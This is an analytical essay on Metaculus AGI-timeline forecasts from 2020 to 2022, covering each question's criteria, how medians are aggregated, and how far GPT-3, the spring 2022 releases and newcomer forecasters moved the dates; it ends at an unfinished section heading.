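# Metaculus AGI forecasts from GPT-3 to reasoning models, 2020 to 2026

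## The Metaculus questions and how to read a median date

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can forecast future events and build a public record of accuracy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. It resembles a prediction market, but nobody trades on it. According to its user guide, forecasters enter their probabilities directly, the platform combines them, and each person receives a score once the outcome is known. Since 2020, thousands of people have used it to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Journalists, economists and policy analysts quote these dates, often as a gauge of how far a new AI model has changed expectations.

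AGI means, roughly, an AI system that can do most of what people can do, but researchers disagree about the exact definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, defines it primarily as systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. The study cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

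Metaculus questions use resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question, instead of an abstract definition of AGI. Forecasters predict when some system will meet those conditions, whether or not anyone would call it AGI. The forecasts for the three relevant questions differ by years.

### The three questions

The weakly general AI question is number 3479 on the platform. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gives its opening date as 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full criteria, which require a single system to pass four tests:

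- a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person, at the level of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- a score of at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
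- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with all 24 rooms explored after less than 100 hours of play.

The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or to report its progress in the game, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question resolves to the day the system and its abilities first became public, so a ruling in 2028 could give a date in 2026.

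In 2020 this was known as "the Metaculus AGI question". Matthew van der Merwe quoted its criteria on 8 October 2020 in a comment on a forum post by Linch (2020), *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*. The quoted text defined "an artificial general intelligence" by the same four tests. He warned that this was quite different from the usual meaning of AGI and that nobody knew how many forecasters had read the detailed criteria. Another commenter, jacobpfau, thought most forecasters were used to checking for such differences. A post from 2020 that mentions the Metaculus date for AGI usually means the question that now has "weakly" in its title.

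The general AI question, number 5121, sets a higher bar. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to meet four criteria. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask it and may send images and audio as well as text. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first attempt. The weakly general AI question describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, while this one requires only that at least some humans can complete them.

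The general AI question opened too late to provide a forecast from before GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. Only the weakly general AI question and the parity question existed then. The general AI question's page lists an opening date of 23 August 2020, but forecasting may have begun later. In the same comment thread of 8 October, jacobpfau mentioned helping with "Matt Barnett's new question", very probably this one, and added that the feedback period was still open. The criteria also rely on a dataset from September 2020 and a car kit described as "circa-2021", so somebody edited the text after the listed opening.

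The edits also mean that forecasts from 2021 and 2026 are not quite about the same event. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that mirrors the question, has a copy of the criteria that requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam set as well as the 90% average. For those exams, the copy made on 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. A system with one very weak subject would fail under the older wording and could pass under the newer one, though this change is small beside the robotics requirement.

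The parity question, number 384, is the oldest of the three. Anthony (2016) opened it on 1 December 2016 as *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market with an earlier deadline, quotes the criteria. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet but not consult another person.

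Its forecast is a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with the dates from the other two. The probability cannot exceed 100% and had reached 96% by late November 2025, so good news about AI could barely raise it.

### From individual forecasts to a median date

On a date question, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads 100% of probability across possible dates, with more on the dates they think are more likely. The platform combines these curves into one, called the community prediction.

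Recent forecasts count for more in the blend. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. The effect is strong on a large question. With 1,900 standing forecasts, roughly the number of people who have forecast on the general AI question, the newest 60 or so carry half of the weight. The newest forecast weighs more than 100,000 times as much as the one in position 1,000.

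Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight because many people forecast once and never return, and an estimate from 2021 reflects what its author knew in 2021. Without the weights, hundreds of stale forecasts would hold the median in place long after active forecasters had changed their minds. The drawback is that a few dozen newcomers can move the median even if everyone who forecast before them still holds the same view.

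A combined forecast can also change when a forecaster withdraws. Metaculus gives the example of three people who put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, for a median of 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%, even though the other two have not changed their forecasts.

The forecasts are also not independent of one another, since everyone can see the community prediction except for a short period after a question opens. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the scoring of the time rewarded people for copying it. One of its authors, who ranked in the platform's top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying alone. People who copy also tend not to update often. In the 2020 comment thread, jacobpfau had noticed recent forecasts "piling in on the median" on some questions. Copying slows the response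 to news, because each copied forecast adds fresh weight to the old answer. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, expect Metaculus to react more slowly than financial markets because nobody on it is betting.

The median date is where the blended curve reaches 50%, and the quartiles are where it reaches 25% and 75%. For example, a copy of the general AI question from no later than 22 February 2025 shows a median of 4 April 2030, with quartiles of 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038. The community thus saw a one-in-four chance that a system would meet the criteria before mid-October 2026, an even chance by April 2030, and a one-in-four chance that it would take until after April 2038. It gave a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199.

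The early quartile is three and a half years before the median, and the late quartile is eight years after it. This skew is normal for such questions, because the event cannot come much sooner than now but can come arbitrarily late. A headline that reduces the forecast to "AGI in 2030" omits the range between the quartiles, which spans more than eleven years and had only a 50% chance of containing the answer.

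Late in 2026 the same question had almost the same median. A copy from between 10 November and 6 December shows a Metaculus median of 15 April 2030, eleven days later than the reading from early 2025. But the earlier reading put the event about 5.1 years away, and the later one put it about 3.4 years away. It is therefore accurate to say either that the median barely moved or that AGI came closer.

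The median date and the years remaining carry different information. Years remaining is the gap between the day of the reading and the median date, and it shrinks by one year every year even if forecasters change nothing. Evidence that a new model impressed forecasters therefore has to come from the median date moving earlier, not from a smaller gap. If the median date moves one year later each year, the event stays the same distance away and seems to be receding. Part of any move to a later date is mechanical, because each year without the event rules out some of the earliest dates.

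Two matching readings can also hide a lot of movement. The median forecast was a date in April 2030 at two readings almost two years apart, but in October 2025, between those readings, it was October 2033.

### Where old readings come from

The best source is Metaculus's own history of each question, which gives the median for any past day. Andrews and Farboodi used it to measure changes around AI model releases. Most published accounts rely on weaker sources, such as a saved copy of a question page, a forum post or a news story.

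The most common error is to confuse the two questions, whose titles differ by a single word. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post, reports their medians separately. On 31 October 2022 the median was 2028 for the weakly general AI question and 2040 for the general one. A writer who took the "before" figure from one and the "after" figure from the other could create or erase a shift of twelve years. Sarma and colleagues cover the weak and strong criteria in one statement, that estimates had fallen from 50 years to five. That statement gives the direction of the change but can't be used to date it, and the two medians were still about six years apart in October 2025.

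Metaculus' own records can be unclear about which question or forecast a date comes from. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first ...* (2020) asked people to predict a future AGI forecast, and it resolved to June 2030. It opened on 15 July 2020, more than five weeks before the listed opening of the general AI question, so it most likely refers to the weakly general one. The phrase "top forecasters" is also ambiguous, because until November 2024 the platform ran a separate Metaculus Prediction that gave more weight to people with good track records. An old figure may come from that rather than from the community prediction.

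Medians rounded to the year are too coarse for measuring small changes. The forum post gives the exact day of each reading but only the year of each median, so "2028" could mean any date from January to December. That is precise enough to show a fall from 2040 to 2030, but not a four-month shift after a model release.

News stories and screenshots often have the opposite fault of giving a precise median without the date it was read. The Decoder reported that the Metaculus community "currently" expected weak human-like AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had forecast in early 2020. Readers can date that median only by the article's publication date, and the writer may have looked at the page days before. One saved copy of the weakly general AI question shows a median of 14 October 2026, with quartiles of 1 September 2025 and 8 May 2029, but no date of reading. The number of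 forecasters helps a little, since the copy shows 1,581 and the question had about 1,700 by October 2025, so the copy is older than that.

Saved copies can also carry the wrong date. A search index gives both August and November 2025 for one copy of the weakly general AI question, with a median of 10 November 2027. An index may record the day it last revisited a page while still serving older text. Details on the page sometimes help date a copy. The copy of the general AI question with the October 2033 median displays news headlines from 11 October 2025, so it must have been saved on or after that day. Longterm Wiki's copy is easier to date because it records the day of capture, 15 March 2026, and includes the dated axis of the forecast graph.

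To connect a change in the forecast with a particular release, one needs readings of the same statistic on the same question from before and after the release, as close to it as possible. One also needs to know what else happened in the event window, the days between the two readings, because the difference reflects everything forecasters learned in that time. Andrews and Farboodi count five dates with major model releases between 30 January and 27 February 2025 alone, and any or none of those releases could have caused a change in the forecast over that month.

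A narrow window around a release date can also miss part of the effect. Andrews and Farboodi note that outside testers had some models before the public did, and that the evaluation group METR received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early. News can reach some forecasters before the official date, so if a median was already falling a month before a release, the drop is poor evidence that the release influenced forecasts.

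## GPT-3 and the forecasts of 2020 and 2021

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and on 11 June it began giving selected users access to the model through a programming interface (API). GPT-3 is a language model, meaning OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It kept the basic design of its predecessor, GPT-2, but had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 1.5 billion.

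The larger model could do a surprising amount without further training. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as English words followed by their French translations, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern correctly. OpenAI's researchers called this few-shot learning and found that it improved as models grew. Until then, developers had usually needed to train a model separately for each new task, using examples labelled by people.

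Some readers took this as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models with more data and computing power could get much of the way to general intelligence without fundamentally new methods. In *July 2020 News*, the essayist Gwern (2020) reported having "considerably expanded" an essay on the hypothesis and on what GPT-3 implied. Axios (2020) was more reserved, writing on 22 July that GPT-3 might be the field's equivalent of the iPhone but was a long way from genuine artificial intelligence.

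*My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) explains in unusual detail why Irpan, who worked on machine learning for robots, changed his forecast. In 2015 he had put the median date for AGI at 2050. In August 2020 he moved it to 2045, and moved the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035. He had expected a shortage of human labels to hold the field back. By his reading of two scaling studies, a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, which people would have had to label. But GPT-3 had learned from web text without anyone checking every sentence. He also raised the share of progress he credited to computing power from 50% to 65%, and saw no good argument for being confident that a model 100 times larger would be much like GPT-3.

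Irpan had already revised his dates before people started experimenting with GPT-3, though the model prompted him to write the post. Someone who knew only his two forecasts and GPT-3's release date would probably have attributed the whole change to the model.

### The weakly general AI question before and after GPT-3

The weakly general AI question is the only one of the two questions open before GPT-3 that has a median date. The parity question has a probability instead, which showed no lasting rise before 2022.

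The only figure for the forecast before the paper comes from a 2023 article in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It puts the forecast in early 2020 at 2050 and the number of forecasters at the start at about 20. The writer seems to have read the date off the left edge of a graph. The article is also inconsistent about how long the forecast took to change. Its summary says the forecast moved 25 years in one year, but its text spreads that change over the period since early 2020.

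The next two readings come from comments under a forum post by Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. Greg Colbourn recalled that the median had reached a low of 2032 in August 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, gave 2032 for November 2020. Neither gave the question's number, but a third commenter described it as asking about one unified system that could do four tasks, which fits the weakly general AI question.

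Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) contains the only one of these readings published at the time. On 8 February 2021, the median forecast was 2036, with quartiles of 2029 and 2059. Forecasters gave about a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within the next few years and another 10% that it would take more than a century.

| Date of reading | Median | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
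| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 30 | The Decoder, in hindsight |
| August 2020 | 2032 | About 12 | Comment under Leong's 2022 post |
| November 2020 | 2032 | About 12 | Comment under Leong's 2022 post |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | About 15 | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | About 26 | Comment under Leong's 2022 post |

At face value, the median moved about 18 years earlier between early 2020 and August. GPT-3 is the obvious candidate cause, since its paper and first public demonstrations both fall in that interval. But none of these accounts includes a reading from the weeks just before or after the paper, or from around the opening of the API, so the fall could have begun in February or in July.

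The small number of forecasters is a bigger problem. If the platform's present weighting formula applied then, the newest four or five of 20 forecasts carried half the weight. A few newcomers with early dates could have moved the median by a decade even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind. The group was still small in about March 2022, when a commenter under Leong's post counted 284 forecasters. With that many, the newest 22 or so would carry half the weight.

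GPT-3 may well have caused part of the fall, and 18 years is best treated as an upper limit on its effect. Separating that effect from the effect of new forecasters joining would require the individual forecasts from that spring and summer, sorted by whether each person had forecast before.

### Was AGI 50 years away in 2020?

The common claim that Metaculus forecasts put AGI about 50 years away in 2020 does not match any of the readings above for the weakly general AI question. It would mean a median of about 2070, two decades later than even the reading from before GPT-3. Sarma and colleagues give the same 50-year figure without separating the two questions.

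The claim could be true of the general AI question, but only from late August 2020 onward. No published account appears to give that question's first median, which already reflected three months of news about GPT-3.

A slide by the investment firm ARK Invest, *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), puts AGI 80 years away before GPT-3 and 50 years away when OpenAI announced the model, and credits the data to Metaculus. Its criteria, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, are those of the general AI question. That question did not exist when OpenAI announced GPT-3, so neither figure can be a reading of it from the time. The slide doesn't explain where the earlier values came from.

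Indirect evidence suggests that the median forecast on the general AI question started well under 50 years away. In a comment under a post by Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Gabe M plotted the question's history and fitted a straight line to it. The forecast date on that line moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year and would have matched the current date in October 2025. Extended back to August 2020, the line gives a median of about 2054, or 33 years away. The actual forecasts rose through 2021 and then dropped, so the earliest ones were probably below the line. This reconstruction is rough, and with only a handful of forecasters, the median could have been almost anything in the question's first days. Still, a median that stayed near 2070 for any length of time in 2020 would be hard to reconcile with the plot.

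### Arguments for earlier and later dates

The fullest set of arguments from that summer is in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong inspired by Irpan's post. Participants drew probability curves for the arrival of human-level AGI and explained them. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* counts 14 forecasts. The combined forecast, which gave more weight to those that readers had voted up, had a median of 20 June 2047, about 15 years later than the Metaculus median that month. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since participants chose their own and the Metaculus tests were easier than most people's idea of AGI.

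Ethan Perez did use a Metaculus definition, which he summarised as one model that can see, talk, act and reason. He gave a 25% chance that researchers would get there by scaling up and combining existing techniques. His route had three stages:

- a language model with human-level ability, to which he gave a 3/4 chance;
- the addition of vision, so that the model could discuss pictures or solve exam problems with diagrams, with a 2/3 chance;
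- the ability to act, for example by navigating web pages, with a 1/2 chance.

Multiplied together, these make 1/4. If this route worked, he expected AGI around 2029. Otherwise the field would need several breakthroughs, which he thought could come at any time in the century or later. His overall median was 2046, 14 years later than the platform's, even though he took scaling seriously and used the platform's criteria.

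Daniel Kokotajlo put more weight on scaling and gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030. He argued that if existing trends continued, they would produce a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 within about three years, with human-level performance on almost every text task. A participant called SDM was willing to grant much of this, but gave only a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 because he considered language comprehension just one of several hard and separate problems. He thought a much larger GPT might write excellent text and still be unable to plan over long periods or discover new kinds of action, and he saw no reason to expect scale alone to produce those abilities.

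Tim Dettmers, who worked on very large language models, objected on physical grounds. He argued that chips were nearing the limits of how small their parts could be and how much heat they could shed, and that adding processors brought diminishing returns because they had to communicate. He considered two further orders of magnitude of capability realistic and anything beyond that wishful thinking. He estimated that network designs that scale better would add only one or two orders of magnitude, still leaving machines far short of the human brain. In contrast, another participant, commenting on Perez's forecast, thought that new kinds of memory and denser connections between chips could allow models ten million times larger within 15 years, given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Part of Dettmers' pessimism came from his definition, under which AGI must not make silly mistakes.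 He said he would largely agree with Perez if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average.

A forecaster called datscilly started from history instead. He made his forecast after reading an article about GPT-3, but he used a rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. AI research had existed for 64 years, since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within another 64 years, or by 2084. It gives a 25% chance within about 21 years and a 75% chance within 192. He then considered what would follow if current machine learning did scale to AGI, and got a middle range of 2028 to 2045. He noted that this range was closer to the Metaculus forecast. His reasoning suggests that the Metaculus median was about what people would forecast if they assumed existing methods would suffice.

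Others in the thread thought people had overreacted to GPT-3. One put the median at 2079, citing the work needed to turn expensive demonstrations into economic results and the difficulty of automating every essential task. In a later update, the same person added that automating physical labour was a high bar. This last objection applies directly to the general AI question, which includes a model car task, but has little bearing on the weakly general one, which has no robotics test. Irpan listed weaknesses in GPT-3: it could attend to only a limited stretch of text, needed careful prompting, and had no goals of its own.

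The criteria gave Metaculus forecasters another reason for caution, because GPT-3 handled only text, while the weakly general AI question requires a system to read images of exam pages and explore a video game. A better language model was therefore much weaker evidence about the game than about some of the other tests. In October 2020, in the comments on Linch's post, the forecaster jacobpfau called the game requirement "quite important" and thought the question would be far from AGI without it.

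### The drift to later dates in 2021

The median had moved from 2032 to 2036 by February 2021, and to 2047 by October. The February distribution put very roughly 12 to 15% of the probability between 2036 and 2047, so the median would move those 11 years if forecasters as a group shifted only about that much probability from before 2047 to after it. Because the distribution had a long tail, a modest loss of confidence could look like a much larger one.

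No reading from December 2021 is available for this question. The nearest later one, October 2042, dates from about spring 2022.

Forecasts on the general AI question also moved to later dates. Commenting on Gabe M's plot in 2023, Gwern was puzzled that they had done so through all of 2021 before reversing. Gwern thought research results had steadily favoured scaling that year, and saw no event in December that would explain the turn. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to place the turn in a particular month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021. The comments don't include dated medians for 2021, so the size of the shift is unknown.

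Colbourn asked whether forecasters had moved later because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4. That is plausible for people who had expected another hundredfold jump within a year or so, but nobody in the thread produced evidence for it. New forecasters with later dates could have had the same effect. The passing of a year without AGI explains little of the change, because it ruled out only a few percent of the probability, enough to move the median by a few years at most.

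In an update a year later, Kokotajlo moved his median slightly earlier, to 2030, but lowered his probability for the years up to 2025. He had come to think that scaling would require a great deal of software engineering and eventually new chip factories, as well as money. In February 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters were roughly evenly split on whether GPT would bring in $1 billion of revenue by a set deadline.

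GPT-3 may have contributed to the median's drop in 2020, but the drop did not last. By October 2021 the median had returned to within about three years of its starting point, and forecasters expected to wait more than twice as long for a weakly general system as they had in August 2020.

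## The fall in the medians in 2022, before ChatGPT

The medians on both the weakly general AI question and the general AI question fell sharply in April 2022. By the end of October they were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. Many people credit ChatGPT with the large drop in AGI forecasts around that time, but OpenAI released it on 30 November, after most of the drop on the weakly general question and probably most of the drop on the general one.

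Five AI systems from that spring and summer are the main candidates for the cause:

- Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented on 29 March, had 70 billion parameters but outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model on the same computing budget, because it had learned from far more text.
- PaLM, which Google announced on 4 April, had 540 billion parameters and could explain jokes and solve word problems that took several steps.
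- DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced on 6 April, produced realistic images from written descriptions.
- Gato, which DeepMind described on 12 May in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.
- Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June, was a version of PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. It solved about half of a set of competition mathematics problems on which the previous best system had managed about 7%.

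### The weakly general AI question

This question's median had already moved from 2047 in October 2021 to 2043 at about the start of April 2022. The 2043 figure comes from a comment on *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a LessWrong post. The commenter wrote, probably around 9 April, that the median had moved from 2043 to 2039 within a week.

The median kept falling. On 12 April, Leong reported that it was 2036. Six days later, the Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) put it at 2033 and called the drop the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

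Another blog post, *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), includes a log of the days that followed. At about 2 p.m. on 19 April the median was in November 2032. By 4:42 p.m. it was 14 June 2032, and by 5:34 the next morning, 6 February 2032. The median had moved about nine months earlier in less than 16 hours, with no major release in between. The Astral Codex Ten post had described the question to a large readership the day before, which may have brought in new forecasters.

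The whole distribution moved earlier, but the median moved most. Around 9 April, forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival before April 2029. By 20 April, the early quartile was 2026, the median 2032 and the late quartile 2044, according to a comment on a post by Gaensbauer (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. The early quartile had moved about three years and the median about seven. The earlier distribution had only about 20% of the probability between 2030 and 2039, so raising the chance of arrival before 2032 from roughly 35% to 50% was enough to move the median by seven years.

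The next median in the log, recorded on 19 June, is 9 January 2029, three years earlier than the one recorded on 21 April. DeepMind announced Gato between those dates. Gato was more directly relevant to the criteria than the April releases, because the criteria require one system to handle both language and a video game. In *Is Gato the Generalist AI We've Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?*, Hans (2022) reasoned that a system that could already play Atari games and write text might well do both at once within a few years. But Hans pointed out that Gato could take in only a short stretch of data at a time and would struggle to write more than one coherent paragraph.

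According to Hans's article of 24 June, the median had just dropped from June 2033 to January 2027. Those figures overstate the change that followed the announcement of Gato on 12 May. A median of June 2033 fits mid-April, almost four weeks before the announcement, so the comparison includes part of the April fall. January 2027 is also two years earlier than the readings logged on 19 and 22 June, though the median may have dipped to 2027 in the days after the announcement and then partly recovered. Based on the dated readings, the lasting change between late April and mid-June was about three years at most, and it is unclear from them how much of it came before 12 May.

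The table sets the readings for both questions beside the releases.

| Date in 2022 | Release | Weakly general AI median | General AI median | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A year ago" in spring 2023 | | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 29 March | Chinchilla | | | |
| About 2 April | | 2043 | | *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* |
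| 4 April | PaLM | | | |
| 6 April | DALL-E 2 | | | |
| About 9 April | | 2039 | | *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* |
| 12 April | | 2036 | | Leong |
| 18 April | | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 20 April | | 2032 | 2045 | Comment under Gaensbauer |
| 21 April | | 30 January 2032 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
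| 12 May | Gato | | | |
| 19 June | | 9 January 2029 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 30 June | Minerva | | | |
| 3 July | | 21 March 2029 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 31 October | | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |

In spring 2023 this median stood at January 2026. It had fallen by about 17 years in a year, and about 14 of those years came before ChatGPT. Even if the April fall is excluded by starting from the reading of 21 April, nearly four of the remaining six years came before ChatGPT.

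### The general AI question: 17 of 26 years

The general AI question has fewer dated readings. In spring 2023, The Decoder reported a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. The median on 31 October 2022 was 2040. On these figures, it fell by about 17 years before ChatGPT's release and by almost 9 years after it, so about two thirds of the fall came first.

The mid-2057 median is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because its only source is The Decoder's article, which gives no exact date for it. The article mentions a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 from 22 March 2023, so "a year ago" should mean late March 2022 or a little later. It can't mean later than 20 April, because the comment under Gaensbauer's post gives a median of 2045 for that day, with quartiles of 2032 and 2067. If both figures are right, the median fell about 12 years within a few weeks.

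Such a fall is plausible because the median for the weakly general AI question fell by more than ten years over the same weeks. For that question, The Decoder's figure for "a year ago", October 2042, agrees well with what people wrote at the time.

In the comments under Leong's 2023 post, Gabe M fitted a second straight line to the general AI forecasts, using only those from 2022 onward. It fell by 16 years per calendar year and would have met the current date on 31 October 2023. Working back along this line gives a median of about 2053 on 1 January 2022 and about 2040 on 31 October 2022, and the later figure matches the dated reading. The commenter dsj thought the forecasts had dropped very steeply in early 2022 and then stayed fairly flat. If so, a straight line would run below the true median at the start of the year, and a peak of 2057 would fit the data.

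The share of the fall that came before ChatGPT still depends heavily on where one starts:

| Starting median | Fall before ChatGPT | Total fall to October 2031 | Share before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2057 (The Decoder, no exact date) | About 17 years | About 26 years | About two thirds |
| 2053 (fitted line, 1 January 2022) | About 13 years | About 21 years | About 60% |
| 2045 (20 April 2022) | About 5 years | About 14 years | Just over a third |

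The last row leaves out the April fall, so it is a lower limit for the whole year. In that row, the general AI median moved further in the five months after October 2022 than in the six months before. The claim that most of the fall came before ChatGPT therefore depends on the fall during a few weeks in the spring.

### The parity question

The parity question followed a similar path. According to Andrews and Farboodi, its probability moved up and down from 2016 until early 2022. It rose steeply and almost without interruption from January to June 2022, rose again after ChatGPT's release, and was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023.

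The rise began in January, about two months before DeepMind presented Chinchilla. Forecasts on the other two questions also seem to have turned early. The weakly general median had come down from its high of October 2021, and Gwern placed the turning point for the general AI question at around December 2021. The releases of March and April came too late to have started the change.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which users get a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, may have been an earlier cause. In the comments under Leong's 2023 post, dsj noted that the technique was beginning to attract attention at about that time. It made existing models noticeably better at reasoning problems without new training, which could have persuaded some forecasters that they had underestimated those models. But without a firm date for when the medians began to fall, the evidence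 linking the fall to any one result is weak.

### The forum dispute of April 2022

People soon began to argue about the fall in the median, starting with the LessWrong post *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. It was addressed to leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The post cited PaLM and two projects that connected language models to images and robots. Based on one week's papers, its author put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. On 10 April the author withdrew the call for an alarm as rash but stood by the probability.

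One commenter objected that the Metaculus forecasts did not seem to have changed meaningfully in recent weeks. Someone replied that they were changing and that a small number of people could change them, citing a rule of thumb that about √*n* new forecasts will substantially move the community prediction on a question with *n* forecasters. The question had 298 forecasters, so about 18 new forecasts would be enough, and nearly that many had arrived in the past week. The rule is roughly consistent with Metaculus's current weighting formula, which would give the newest 18 of 298 forecasts about 43% of the weight.

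Leong called the six-year drop a massive update, attributed it to the recent papers, and argued that people should prepare for AGI to arrive early, for instance by speeding up work on AI alignment. Greg Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had treated PaLM as equivalent to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

Others in the same thread suspected a change in who was forecasting. AllAmericanBreakfast noticed that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%. He suggested that excitement about the papers, panic on LessWrong and publicity from a popular blog had drawn them in, but said he could not tell whether they had thought carefully or followed the crowd. Basil Halperin distinguished between established forecasters who had changed their minds and newcomers who had always expected AGI soon. He argued that both would be equally informative in a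 market with real money, but that on a forecasting platform the newcomers' effect might reflect only a change in the mix of people.

The counts in the two discussions support the suspicion. Halperin found that the number of forecasters grew from 284 to 354 in a month. It was still 298 around 9 April, so about 56 of the 70 newcomers arrived in the few days before 12 April. That is three times as many as the square-root rule requires. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated in those days, the newcomers would have held about four fifths of the total weight under the present formula. They could have caused the whole drop over those days by themselves.

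They arrived within a week of PaLM and DALL-E 2, but also just after a wave of alarm on LessWrong, so the timing does not show what brought them. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had posted there that he expected AI to kill nearly everyone fairly soon. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* pointed out that many Metaculus AI forecasters read LessWrong, and that an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher had moved a related question by a few percentage points. Its author, who admitted to being among the panicky, worried about an information cascade, in which people in a close-knit group adopt one another's views without new evidence. Yudkowsky's post contained little new information about when AGI would arrive, so any effect it had on the median would have been through such a cascade.

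Some commenters had doubts about the median regardless of whether it moved. One called it essentially a poll of people trying to do well, since it gave no extra weight to forecasters who had good track records or were willing to bet, and noted that the question had attracted only three comments in a month. Another thought people who had been trying to forecast AI found the new papers less surprising, so earlier forecasts may already have allowed for them. RyanCarey warned that the four tests were almost solved already and that passing them would not mean AI could do all human work. This objection is weaker for the harder general AI question, whose median also fell steeply.

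After April 2022 the median kept falling, to 2029 by June and 2028 by October, whereas after the 2020 drop it had returned to the 2040s within about a year. This suggests that a few dozen excited newcomers don't explain the whole fall, because a brief panic should have faded as calmer forecasters joined or updated their forecasts.

A figure from the summer also suggests that the change went beyond newcomers. On 26 April 2022 Metaculus closed its question on when top forecasters would expect AGI as of 1 July. The median answer was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The actual figure was June 2030, earlier than even the early quartile. If that figure came from the weakly general AI question, as seems likely, the top forecasters' date was only about 15 months later than the community median of 21 March 2029. People with good records had by then moved to early dates too, or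 had held them all along.

Forecasters in another 2022 tournament expected advanced AI later than Metaculus did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament for four months and included superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on shorter-term questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median for an "advanced AI" system as 2060, on a day in October when the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The tournament's criteria were easier, since they included *Montezuma's Revenge* but no robotics test. The tournament's experts, some of whom specialised in other risks, gave 2046. Some teams cited the recent shift in other forecasts as a reason to expect AI sooner, so the tournament's forecasts were not fully independent evidence.

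AI researchers as a group had hardly changed their forecasts either. A commenter on the fire alarm post reported later in 2022 that a survey by the research group AI Impacts put the median date for human-level machine intelligence at 2059, compared with 2061 in 2016. The survey used a more demanding definition than either Metaculus question, which may explain the later date but not why it changed so little.

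### Single releases or a run of results

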